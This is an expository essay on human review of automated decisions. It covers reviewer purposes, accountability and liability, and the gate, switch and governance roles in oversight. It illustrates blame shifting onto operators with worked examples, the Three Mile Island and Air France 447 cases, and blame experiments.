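# Human review of algorithmic decisions: authorization, monitoring, governance and who answers for failures

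## What a human reviewer is for, and what accountability means

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person checks what a computer system has decided or recommended, usually before the result takes effect. Welfare agencies, hospitals, employers, police forces and armies all do it in some form, and governments often require it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points to more than forty government policies that require human oversight of algorithms or human involvement in their decisions. Lawmakers rarely specify what the reviewer should achieve, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the reviewer failed.

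Suppose a city benefits office pays 900 euros a month to a woman with a part-time job. The office runs software that compares the income claimants declare with payroll records. The records show higher wages for her, so the software proposes cutting her payment to 620 euros. A caseworker opens the file, sees the old income, the new income and the proposed amount, and presses "confirm". The cut takes effect, but the woman's regular wages have not changed. Her employer had given her some back pay in a lump sum, and the software counted it as monthly income.

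The company that built the software is the provider. The benefits office, which uses the software under its own authority, is the deployer. The caseworker is the reviewer, and the claimant is the affected person.

A human in the loop is a person who must act before a system's decision can take effect. The caseworker is one because nothing happens until she presses the button. She is a "gate" in the process, a term from *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), whereas other people watch a system that acts without them or decide whether it runs at all. Crootof and colleagues use "human in the loop" more broadly, for anyone who takes part in an individual decision made with an algorithm. They deliberately include people who have no real influence on the result, because the law often puts such people in the loop.

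The loop in "human in the loop" was originally a feedback circuit. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes how engineers in the 1940s began to model the person steering a tank or an aircraft with the same kinds of equations they used for the machine, and how their successors modelled the whole closed loop, including the operator. In such a loop, sensors report what the machine is doing, a command goes back to it, and the sensors report the effect. In supervisory control, which Sheridan's own work made familiar, the person sets goals and limits, and the machine carries out the task with its own sensors and motors. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, suggest that a drawing of this arrangement by Sheridan and his co-authors may be one of the earliest to show such a loop. They also argue that the metaphor fits decision review badly, because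 a decision is not routinely fed back to the source of its inputs. For example, the caseworker may never learn that a cut to a claimant's benefits was wrong unless the claimant complains. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds that current usage mixes three lineages, in which the human is a user who must prevent accidents (from aviation), one who authorizes grave actions (from autonomous weapons) or one whose responses help to train the model (from machine learning).

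### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that a human in the loop may serve. They call the list illustrative, and one person often serves several of these purposes at once.

Most people expect a human reviewer to correct the software's mistakes. The caseworker might catch a factual error, such as the arrears. She might also notice that a result that is right for most people is wrong for this person. The paper's example is a medical risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, applied to a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse them. Or she might correct for bias if the software proposes cuts more readily for one group than another, although a reviewer who sees one file at a time would struggle to notice this.

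There is some evidence that having a human reviewer correct errors helps. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and, if they did not answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit put the error rate at 93 percent. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong, which is lower but still high. The reviewers may not account for the whole difference, because the cases they saw may have differed from the others. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination.

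Resilience is a role similar to correction, in which the reviewer steps in when the system breaks down. If the payroll feed fails overnight and the software proposes a cut for every claimant in the city, somebody has to be able to stop the cuts.

Two further purposes concern the affected person more than the accuracy of the result. A human can justify a decision by giving reasons that the claimant can accept or contest. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. It also found that people cared far more about where the data came from than about who or what made the decision, so adding a reviewer may increase legitimacy less than an office hopes. A human may also protect dignity. The strong form of this argument is that letting a machine alone make a weighty decision about a person degrades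 that person, whatever the result. The weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find easier to accept, is that a human respects the claimant by doing something useful for her, such as hearing her side.

A human reviewer may also be there to take responsibility, so that the organisation or the law has somebody who can answer for the outcome. The authors think this can be legitimate if the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without them, she may be what Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", somebody who takes the blame and legal consequences without having had any real say.

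The other four purposes are less ambitious. A human may slow the process down, which helps when the harm comes from speed. She may be there to preserve a job for a person, which Crootof and colleagues call the "warm body" role. She may be an interface, entering the claimant's details and explaining the resulting letter. Or she may be a stand-in, whose presence lets a regulator or an office show that it has done something about automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

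A person who serves one of these purposes well can be useless for another. To correct errors, the reviewer must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, she needs to understand how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. To take the blame, she only has to be present. The caseworker might explain the cut to the claimant patiently and plainly, but the amount would still be wrong, because her screen showed a monthly income and no payslip. An auditor working out of sight with the full payroll file could have spotted the arrears in a minute, but would not have given the claimant a chance to be heard.

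Some purposes also conflict. A reviewer who slows the process down can be valuable, but that delay becomes a problem when someone has to stop a failing system quickly. Tailoring decisions to individual circumstances sacrifices some of the consistency that made the software attractive, since two claimants with the same income may get different payments because they met different caseworkers. Crootof and colleagues are especially wary of job protection that professionals present as error correction. A better algorithm could also reduce errors, and protecting a doctor's place in the loop may lead to more patient injuries than removing the doctor would.

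They would require regulators, or at least designers, to state which purpose the human reviewer serves. Designers who defended their answer well would face lighter scrutiny, and those who gave an evasive one would be fined. They concede that few designers will admit to wanting a liability sponge, but a stated purpose still gives an evaluator something to measure. For example, an office that says its caseworkers are there to catch errors has to show that they have the payslips they need to do so.

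### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these three words almost interchangeably, but the differences matter a good deal once something has gone wrong. Many languages, including French, German, Dutch and Japanese, have no exact equivalent of "accountability".

Responsibility is the part somebody played in bringing about an outcome, judged by what they knew and what they could have done. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. The most useful definition of accountability comes from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a manager,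 a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a journalist.

Bovens counts a process as accountability only if the actor may face consequences, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anybody, but they still count as accountability forums because their findings can lead a parliament to put pressure on a minister. Bovens also lists fines and civil remedies as consequences, so accountability can end in liability, but each can occur without the other. An insurer may pay a claim without anyone explaining what happened, and an official may face an uncomfortable hearing without owing any money.

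The definition rules out several things that offices call accountability. Publishing the software's documentation is transparency, which helps a forum but does not replace one. A log with the caseworker's name in it becomes part of an accountability relation only when somebody has the standing to ask her about it. Her approval of a cut is a form of control, because it comes before the decision, while accountability in this sense comes after. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later article by Bovens, separates accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, the relation with a forum. An office that boasts of "accountable AI" because a caseworker approves each cut is claiming the virtue, but whether it has the mechanism depends on who can question whom.

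Suppose the claimant complains and the error comes to light. The provider bears most of the responsibility, because its engineers wrote the rule that counts any payment as a monthly one and never told the office about it. But the caseworker is the one held accountable. Her manager asks her why she confirmed the cut and can put a warning in her file, which fully meets Bovens's test for an accountability relation. The office, as the deployer, is liable and has to pay the claimant the missing 280 euros a month. The provider has neither explained nor paid anything, despite being the most responsible. Real law might divide things differently, depending on the country and the contract, but the three concepts allow this result.

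Bovens calls the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot work out who did what. A forum can hold to account the organisation, its head, any of its members, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He considers this last approach, individual accountability, by far the most morally adequate, but it also demands the most of the forum, which has to reconstruct everyone's contribution. In the benefits office, the forum would have to trace the cut back to a line of code in another company, when the file already shows one person's name and click.

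### Three versions of the shield claim

Critics of human review often say that organisations use reviewers as a liability shield, to deflect blame from whoever built or deployed the system. Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, argues that oversight policies create a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Stated this way, the claim combines three different effects that a reviewer's presence might have.

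Adding a human reviewer might take a system outside regulation. In the United States, software that supports a health professional's decision generally doesn't need approval as a medical device if the professional can review the basis of its recommendation. Crootof and colleagues describe how the team behind Sepsis Watch, Duke University's sepsis alert system, worked with regulators to make sure it qualified for this exemption. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation places extra duties on significant decisions that are "solely" automated, which gives companies a reason to add a person, though official guidance doesn't count routine approval without real review as human involvement. A reviewer can also make a decision harder to challenge on procedural grounds. Teachers in Houston successfully argued that secret software scores denied them due process, an argument that is weaker when a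 human has made the decision. One can test whether a reviewer serves this regulatory purpose by checking whether the rules would place heavier duties on the same system without one.

A human reviewer might shift legal liability. If a diagnostic program suggests the wrong illness and the physician accepts it, the physician is currently more likely to be liable than the developer, according to Crootof and colleagues, though they add that the law is unsettled. They contrast this with IDx-DR, which is covered by malpractice insurance because it is one of the few systems that diagnose without a clinician. The evidence on liability consists of court judgments, settlements, insurance policies and the contract clauses in which providers and deployers assign losses to each other.

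Or it might shift public blame to the reviewer, making her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a system over which she had little control. Statutes and judgments contain little evidence about this, so it has to come from press coverage, statements by organisations and inquiries after a failure, and experiments that ask people whom they hold at fault.

Showing that human review changes accountability in one sense doesn't show that it does in others. The caseworker's click may keep the office outside the rules on solely automated decisions, yet the office may still owe the claimant the full amount. If the local paper then runs a story about a careless caseworker, public blame shifts to the caseworker while the office remains liable.

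Crootof and colleagues mostly document incentives for adding a reviewer, which do not show why any particular organisation added one. The Duke team may well have wanted a clinician to look at each alert for the patients' sake. To show that an organisation meant its reviewer to shield it from blame, we would need internal documents, or evidence that it gave the reviewer neither the time nor the power to change anything.

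## Three roles: authorization, monitoring and governance

How much power a person has over an automated decision depends a good deal on what happens when she does nothing. A furniture wholesaler, for example, might use software that matches suppliers' invoices with orders and pays them. Payments over 10,000 euros wait until a finance officer approves them. Smaller payments go out automatically after half an hour. During that time, the software shows a fraud analyst any payment that looks unusual, and she can stop it. The finance director chose the limit, the delay and the rules for what looks unusual. If the finance officer and the fraud analyst are both at lunch, the large payments wait but the small ones still go out.

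### The gate and the switch

Baum and Laux (2026) base their account of human involvement in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* on this difference. The person in the loop is again a gate, because the process cannot produce an effective decision without her. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions unless someone outside it intervenes, and she can prevent, change or override those decisions or stop the process. Her role doesn't depend on her rank or diligence, and Baum and Laux compare her to a switch.

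Engineers more often describe automation in levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a ten-level scale in 2000. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The two levels are adjacent on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between them, from gate to switch. If the wholesaler replaced the finance officer's approval with a two-hour veto window, she would see the same invoices and could refuse the same ones, but on a day when she was ill, the payments would go out without her review. When her approval was required, her absence would have delayed payments and suppliers would have complained within days, whereas a bad payment may go unnoticed for months.

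A compulsory sign-off is still a gate even if the person clicks without looking. The test therefore can't show whether anybody is paying attention, and Baum and Laux don't claim that it can. They reserve the term "human oversight" for a person on the loop who is prepared for the job and able to watch consciously and step in, so as to reduce the system's risks substantially. They read Article 14 of the EU AI Act in the same way. By this definition, a finance officer who carefully refuses bad invoices is not overseeing anything when acting as an approver, which most people will find odd. The choice of word matters little, though, as long as nobody assumes that a compulsory click involves any checking.

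Watching without intervening is a harder case. When the fraud analyst looks at a payment and lets it go, she makes no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux still think her attention counts, because she would have stopped the payment if it had been bad. When she does stop one, she is as necessary to that outcome as the finance officer is to the outcome of every payment she handles. After a failure, the log shows the finance officer's click on each payment she handled, but a payment the analyst checked looks the same as one she never saw unless the software records what she opened.

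The test also gives no answer until we specify the process. Baum and Laux use the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless she overrides it. She is a gate for the lane change and a switch for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, but she may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. Similarly, the finance officer is a gate for invoices above 10,000 euros and has no role in the rest. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build software agents on language models, would call the wholesaler's limit an escalation trigger. The system runs alone until a condition, such as an irreversible action, makes it stop and ask. A company can therefore truthfully say that a human approves its payments even if the human approves very few of them.

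### Before, during and after the decision

Baum and Laux distinguish three forms of oversight by when people on the loop can act. The fraud analyst's oversight is synchronous because she can step in before a payment takes effect. An auditor who reads through the week's payments every Friday works asynchronously. She cannot undo the decisions she reads about, but she can have the rules changed for the following week. The three-month study in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* also covers asynchronous oversight, since its overseers looked at the system periodically.

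The dividing line is whether the person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. Baum and Laux therefore class batch review before release as synchronous, though slow. But their example, in which decisions go out only after the review, fits poorly with their own test. If nothing is released until somebody signs off the batch, that person is a gate. She would be a switch if the batch went out at a set time without her approval, minus any decisions she had removed. The dividing line also excludes a common form of sham oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that a system that asks the user after doing something irreversible is only notifying her and gives her no control.

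The finance director's work is mostly anticipatory because she decides in advance what the system may do. She has to judge whether the range of permitted payments is narrow enough, while the analyst and the auditor judge whether a given payment was acceptable. Engineers also constrain what a system will do later when they design it, so Baum and Laux count a constraint as anticipatory oversight only if somebody sets it for a live system in a particular setting and can revise it in light of the results. A limit that nobody can revise is part of the design. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that anticipatory limits extend live supervision rather than replace it, because they can specify when the system must hand over to a person.

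Practitioners seem to work in all three ways. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, found that they set constraints in advance, followed the agent as it worked and checked the result afterwards. How closely they watched varied with the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the tool and the time they had. The study does not show which of these three practices catch errors.

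### What each role decides and can answer for

Gate and switch describe a person's causal position, but an organisation also needs to know who does which job. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes three roles for software security, where AI models increasingly write, defend and attack code. An operator, whom we have been calling the reviewer, performs or approves individual actions. A supervisor, our monitor, watches a system that acts within agreed limits, can veto or halt it, and audits a sample afterwards. An accountable owner decides what the system is for and which actions may run without approval, accepts the remaining risk, and answers for the results even where no person took part in the action. Ghanem argues that much of the confusion about oversight comes from treating these roles as one job.

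The three roles mostly fit Baum and Laux's categories. The operator is a gate, at least when approving the machine's proposals. The supervisor is a switch, both live and after the fact. The accountable owner exercises anticipatory oversight, but she also decides whether the wholesaler should automate its payments, which Baum and Laux leave out because they cover only systems already in operation. Ghanem is also slightly inconsistent about who sets the limits. In one passage the supervisor defines and tunes them, while in another any change to them is a matter for governance. The owner is probably meant to fix the outer bounds and the supervisor to adjust within them, but anyone who can widen a limit is exercising governance, whatever their job title.

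In *Who Is Actually in the Loop?*, McDonough makes nearly the same division by asking whether a human reviewed the decision, whether a human is monitoring the system, and who owns the system. He adds that these roles are not stages of maturity. Case-by-case review may be right for a legal research assistant but unworkable for a system that takes thousands of actions a day.

The table draws mainly on Ghanem's conditions for effective review. The last row is an inference from the others, based on the principle that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they could neither see nor change.

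| | Reviewer (authorization) | Monitor (monitoring) | Accountable owner (governance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | Whether this decision takes effect | Whether the system carries on, or whether to stop or correct it | Whether to use the system, for what, within what limits and with what staff |
| When | Before each decision takes effect | While the system runs, and afterwards for a sample of cases | Before launch, and again when results or conditions change |
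| Information needed | The evidence in the case, its origin and the system's uncertainty | The state of the whole system, with warnings that arrive early enough | Error rates, complaints and incidents, and whether reviewers and monitors have enough time |
| Authority needed | To refuse or change the decision, and to take the time to check it | To halt the system before harm occurs, without asking permission | To change the limits, pay for staff and withdraw the system |
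| Can fairly answer for | Errors that the file revealed and that she had time to find | Failures that the display showed and that she could still stop | The choice of system, its limits and staffing, and the errors they foreseeably let through |

Ghanem argues that an operator without the competence, information and time for the decision should not count as oversight. In this framework, the accountable owner must be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. A person in governance always makes certain decisions, including whether to change the requirements, retrain or replace a model, disable a control or sign off an incident. Ghanem bases the framework on other people's research and states that the article reports no new experiment.

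An organization can fill the roles and still have nobody who can answer for a particular mistake. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung et al., 2025) describes an invented law firm whose AI assistant suggests changes to contracts. A paralegal approves each suggestion, and a senior lawyer monitors the process. Both have supervisory authority on paper. But the paralegal cannot trace a suggestion back to any rule or precedent, so she can judge only whether it sounds plausible, and the senior lawyer sees even less of how it was produced. If a bad clause gets through, the firm could blame either of them, but neither had the information to prevent it.

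### A fraud that gets past everyone

Suppose a fraudster writes to the wholesaler posing as its timber supplier, and a clerk changes the supplier's bank account on file. Over the next week the software pays four genuine invoices of 9,600 euros each into the fraudster's account. Then a fifth, for 14,000 euros, reaches the finance officer. Her screen shows the supplier, the order and the amount, which all match, but not the bank account. She approves the payment, and the wholesaler has now lost 52,400 euros.

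The finance officer's name is on the largest payment, but she can fairly be held responsible for very little. She should have caught an invoice that exceeded the order, had there been one. But she could not see the new account, and the other 38,400 euros never came to her for review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the same problem with AI agents, where a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a lower-level step.

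The fraud analyst's responsibility depends on what her software showed her. If it flagged four payments to a new account and she had half an hour to review each, she has to account for her decisions. If the finance director had switched that alert off because suppliers often change banks, the analyst had no warning to act on.

The finance director never saw any of the five invoices, but she chose a limit that most timber invoices fall below, so she accepted that nobody would approve them. She also decided what the alerts should cover. If she knew that a clerk could change a bank account based on an email, she can be held responsible for most of the loss. If nobody had told her, she can still be held responsible for not asking, though the case against her is weaker.

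The provider also shares responsibility if it designed the approval screen without the bank account and gave the wholesaler no way to add it, because a deployer can only choose from what the interface offers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the duties for AI agents in a similar way, with developers building the oversight interfaces and deployers choosing which combination of approval, monitoring and batch review to use.

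In a smaller firm, the finance officer might also watch the fraud alerts. She would then authorize large payments and monitor small ones, which is consistent because the two processes are separate. Her position becomes awkward when she oversees a process she takes part in. If she also does the Friday audit, she is checking her own approvals. Baum and Laux accept that this is sometimes unavoidable. Handling the invoices makes her familiar with them, but she loses some of the distance an overseer needs, and she has an interest in not finding her own mistakes. They suggest that someone independent and more senior should look at patterns across many decisions, and that the software should show her where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark. They admit that neither remedy removes the conflict.

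AI agents have made this doubling of roles common. The person who gives an agent a task usually also receives its requests for approval, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer. People also move from one role to the other without anybody reassigning them. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the AI company Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer individual steps than new users but interrupt the agent more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, they have changed from gates into switches. The interruptions suggest that at least some of them are still watching, but the number of interruptions does not show how many problems they missed.

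### The person as an oracle

Baum and Laux's test doesn't measure how much a person can contribute once the system does involve her. A formalisation from computer science addresses this. In computability theory, an oracle machine is an idealised computer that can put a question to an outside source and use the answer without having to work it out itself. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) treat the human as that outside source. They call her an oracle only in the sense that the programmers can't predict her answer and have to build the system to handle whatever she says, without assuming that she is wise or even consistent.

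They count a question to her as a "real query" only if different answers open up different sets of possible results. A box that asks "Are you sure?" and does the same thing either way is not a real query. Nor does a stop button make a question real, because stopping produces no result. Write x for the input, t(x) for what the software computes from it, and f for the person's way of answering. Three arrangements then come apart:

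- In trivial monitoring the person gets no real query. The result is t(x), or nothing if she stops the machine.
- In endpoint action she gets exactly one, at the end, and her answer is the result: f(t(x)).
- In involved interaction she gets more than one, with computation in between. Later questions can depend on earlier answers, and there may be no fixed limit on how many she gets.

Mathematicians would call these a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction. The paper illustrates them with a route planner. The planner can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. The driver can also say she wants to visit her sibling and answer the planner's questions about when, with whom and with how much luggage, and the planner might then recommend the train.

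The mathematics doesn't account for human limits, as the paper acknowledges. It treats twenty fixed yes-or-no questions as equivalent to a single choice from a menu of 2²⁰ options, but a driver can answer twenty questions and can't read a menu with more than a million entries. Outsiders also can't easily tell which arrangement a company has built, because a system might ask the person many questions and then ignore her answers.

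Under this scheme, the finance officer, who can only approve or refuse, is doing trivial monitoring, as is the fraud analyst with her stop button. Baum and Laux's main division separates the two women, but the two schemes are compatible. Baum and Laux ask what happens if the person does nothing, while Chiodo and colleagues ask how many different results she can bring about. The finance officer decides whether the money is sent, but to control how much is sent or where, she would need a screen that let her correct the amount or the account. Similarly, if the benefits caseworker can only confirm or refuse the cut to 620 euros, she cannot enter the right income.

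Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, but they think it makes responsibility harder to attribute. Each real query makes the software express part of its working in terms a person can understand, so many queries break one large black box into several small ones and make the process easier to explain. But the result then depends on a long chain of answers and computations, and it is harder to tell which of them led to the harm. When the person makes only a single choice at the end, we can easily see what she did, but not how the software produced her options. They call this trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it unavoidable.

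"Unavoidable" is probably too strong. The trade-off rests on an informal argument about what investigators can work out afterwards, and doesn't follow from the definitions. If the system records the questions and answers, an investigator can rerun it with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. This won't always work, since a different answer may lead to new questions that nobody asked the person, but it would often narrow the possibilities.

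An arrangement that makes responsibility easy to assign may still only identify a person, without explaining what went wrong. We can easily attribute the approval of the 14,000 euros to the finance officer, but that explains almost nothing about why the money went to the wrong account. Chiodo and colleagues recognize this problem and are wary of making the person liable under any of the three arrangements, unless she acted maliciously or was seriously negligent.

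### Whether there is a loop at all

Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the term "loop" altogether. Besides objecting that a decision system has no return path, they argue that the phrase confuses information with control. A colleague who keeps you "in the loop" sends you news and doesn't normally expect you to act on it, whereas an engineer's control loop also carries commands back to the machine. If the wholesaler emailed its fraud analyst a daily list of completed payments, she would be in the loop in the everyday sense but unable to stop any of them. A company that says "human in the loop" can provide only the email and let customers assume the person has control. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, after greenwashing. They accept that systems which keep learning from people's feedback contain a real loop, but it is designed to train the model, not to provide oversight.

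Wilson and colleagues are right to criticize the loop metaphor, and Baum and Laux also think that talk of being "in" or "on" a loop obscures more than it explains. But the distinction between gate and switch still holds, because neither definition depends on there being a loop. Wilson and colleagues themselves want designers to ask whether a machine acts unless somebody halts it or needs a positive instruction first. They consider this only one question among many. It also matters what the person can see, when she can step in and whether stepping in has any effect, and a label such as "human on the loop" doesn't specify any of these.

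The wholesaler could have a real feedback loop if somebody told the finance director which payments had gone to the wrong account and she changed the limits or alerts in response. Hiring a finance officer to approve invoices does not create that loop.

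## How blame comes to rest on the nearest human

The finance officer and the benefits caseworker are both easy to blame because their names are on the approvals. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, finds the same pattern in much larger accidents. In a heavily automated system, designers, managers, regulators, machines and the operator all have some control over what happens. The operator often has little, but she is the last person to act and the easiest to see. After a failure, journalists and official inquiries tend to focus on what she did and call it "human error", a phrase that usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's. The title compares her to a car's crumple zone, which folds up to protect the driver, because she takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation.

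Elish, an anthropologist, writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Retellings often make a stronger claim. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), for example, describes operators as absorbing all the legal and moral responsibility, however small their part. Elish's two main cases don't support that version, and a court has since contradicted it in one of them.

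### Three Mile Island

A reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The automatic systems shut the reactor down and started backup pumps, as designed. But a valve that had opened to release pressure failed to close, and cooling water drained out through it. The pipes that should have brought in more water were blocked because somebody had left their valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

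The operators faced many alarms and had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. No indicator showed that the backup valves were closed. The operators concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

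Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to what the phrase "human error" left out. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was clogging and chose not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Yet less than two weeks after the meltdown, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission investigating the accident found systemic problems, but also wrote that "except for human failures" it would have been a minor incident.

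These quotations are slightly weaker evidence than Elish suggests. The commission's "human failures" could include those of managers. An Associated Press story she cites said in its first paragraph that the operators went wrong because they couldn't tell what was happening in the reactor, which partly excuses them. Her evidence is a handful of headlines and passages. To find out how general the pattern was, someone would have to go through all the coverage and count whom each article blamed.

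### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protections that normally stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. To recover, he needed to push the nose down, but he kept pulling it up. His colleague tried to take over, but the design of the controls gave neither pilot any way to feel what the other was doing.

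The stall warning then began to mislead them. The wings met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

This is a harder case for Elish than Three Mile Island, and she concedes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But she argues that the system had prepared them badly. The junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours watching an automated aircraft, and pilots lose skills they don't use. She also points to American regulations, which make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over.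 If an accident comes from the interaction between the two, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure is attributed to the pilot.

French investigators listed the frozen sensors, the crew's training, the feedback the aircraft gave them and their responses, but American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was already replacing the sensors.

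In May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform the airlines' crews properly, and Air France had failed to train its pilots for it. The court did not rule out pilot errors, but the presiding judge said of the crew that "nothing can be held against them". She criticised the lower court, which had acquitted both companies in 2023, for ignoring the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Both companies told reporters they would appeal, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

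The judgment supports Elish's view of who had control over the outcome, and it shows that blame doesn't always stay with the nearest human. The companies had always blamed pilot error, but after an eight-week trial the court rejected their account in a judgment of more than 400 pages. Few journalists could have done that work in the week of the crash. But the families waited seventeen years for it, and the court fined each company 225,000 euros, the legal maximum. Bir (2026) notes in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* that the companies acknowledged civil liability even when the lower court acquitted them, so they had accepted liability without accepting blame before this judgment.

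The court arguably went too far the other way. By placing responsibility "solely and entirely" elsewhere, it left the pilots no share, although the official investigation had counted their errors among the causes. The French pilots' union asked for less, objecting to placing responsibility "solely on the pilots" without considering the systemic failures.

Elish herself offers a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The display indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, so the technician delivered it again. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, and Elish suggests two reasons. The first is that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The second is that the technicians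 had no sign of a malfunction except patients' complaints of pain.

If she is right, operators are most exposed to blame when an accident makes news immediately and they could see that something was wrong. The second condition should worry designers, because a warning that doesn't identify the problem may make a reviewer much easier to blame for the harm without making her any better able to prevent it.

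### Whom people blame in experiments

Newspaper coverage can't show whether readers would have blamed the operator without that coverage. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, gave people short descriptions of fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In one kind of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second didn't intervene.

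When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, with no reliable difference between human and machine drivers. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. The table shows how many points higher they rated the human than the machine in those crashes, on a 100-point scale. In the first three studies, the ratings combine blame with causal responsibility.

| Study by Awad and colleagues | Participants | Extra blame for the human |
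|---|---|---|
| 1. Four kinds of shared-control car | 786, recruited online | 16.9 |
| 2. Repeat, with single-driver cars for comparison | 382 in the shared-control conditions | 17.5 |
| 3. Dilemmas between killing one person and killing five | 389 in the shared-control conditions | 3.6 |
| 4. Crashes described in realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The newspaper articles again | 2,000, representative of the US population | 2.6 |

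The gap runs in the same direction in every study, but its size varies. A gap of 17 points could sway a jury, but one of 2.6 points probably wouldn't. The fourth and fifth studies used the same kind of material, so much of the drop between them may be due to differences in who took part. The early studies support the paper's warning that jurors will go too easy on car makers better than the representative one does.

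Elish's metaphor also implies that blame moves from the machine to the person. The averages in Awad, Levine and colleagues' *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, don't quite show that. In the first study, machines that made both mistakes got about 68 points each. Machines that shared the car with a human got 57 as the main driver and 53 as the backup. The humans in those cars got 73 and 78 points, compared with 74 for humans who shared a car with another human. The machine's blame fell but the human's barely changed, so a company may gain from having a person in the car even if that person ends up no worse off than an ordinary driver.

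In medical experiments, participants judge only the human, and what the AI found greatly affects their judgement. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Participants were harsher when an AI program had found the abnormality. AZmed, which sells such programs and so has an interest in the matter, reports that 72.9 percent sided against the radiologist in that condition. Participants were more lenient when the AI had missed the abnormality too, according to Penn State. Telling them how often the AI was wrong also softened their judgement, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

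Hindsight may explain part of this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that jurors find it hard to excuse a missed abnormality once it has been pointed out to them. An AI alert points out the abnormality before the harm happens. Jurors who are told the AI's error rate can see that the radiologist also gets alerts that turn out to be nothing.

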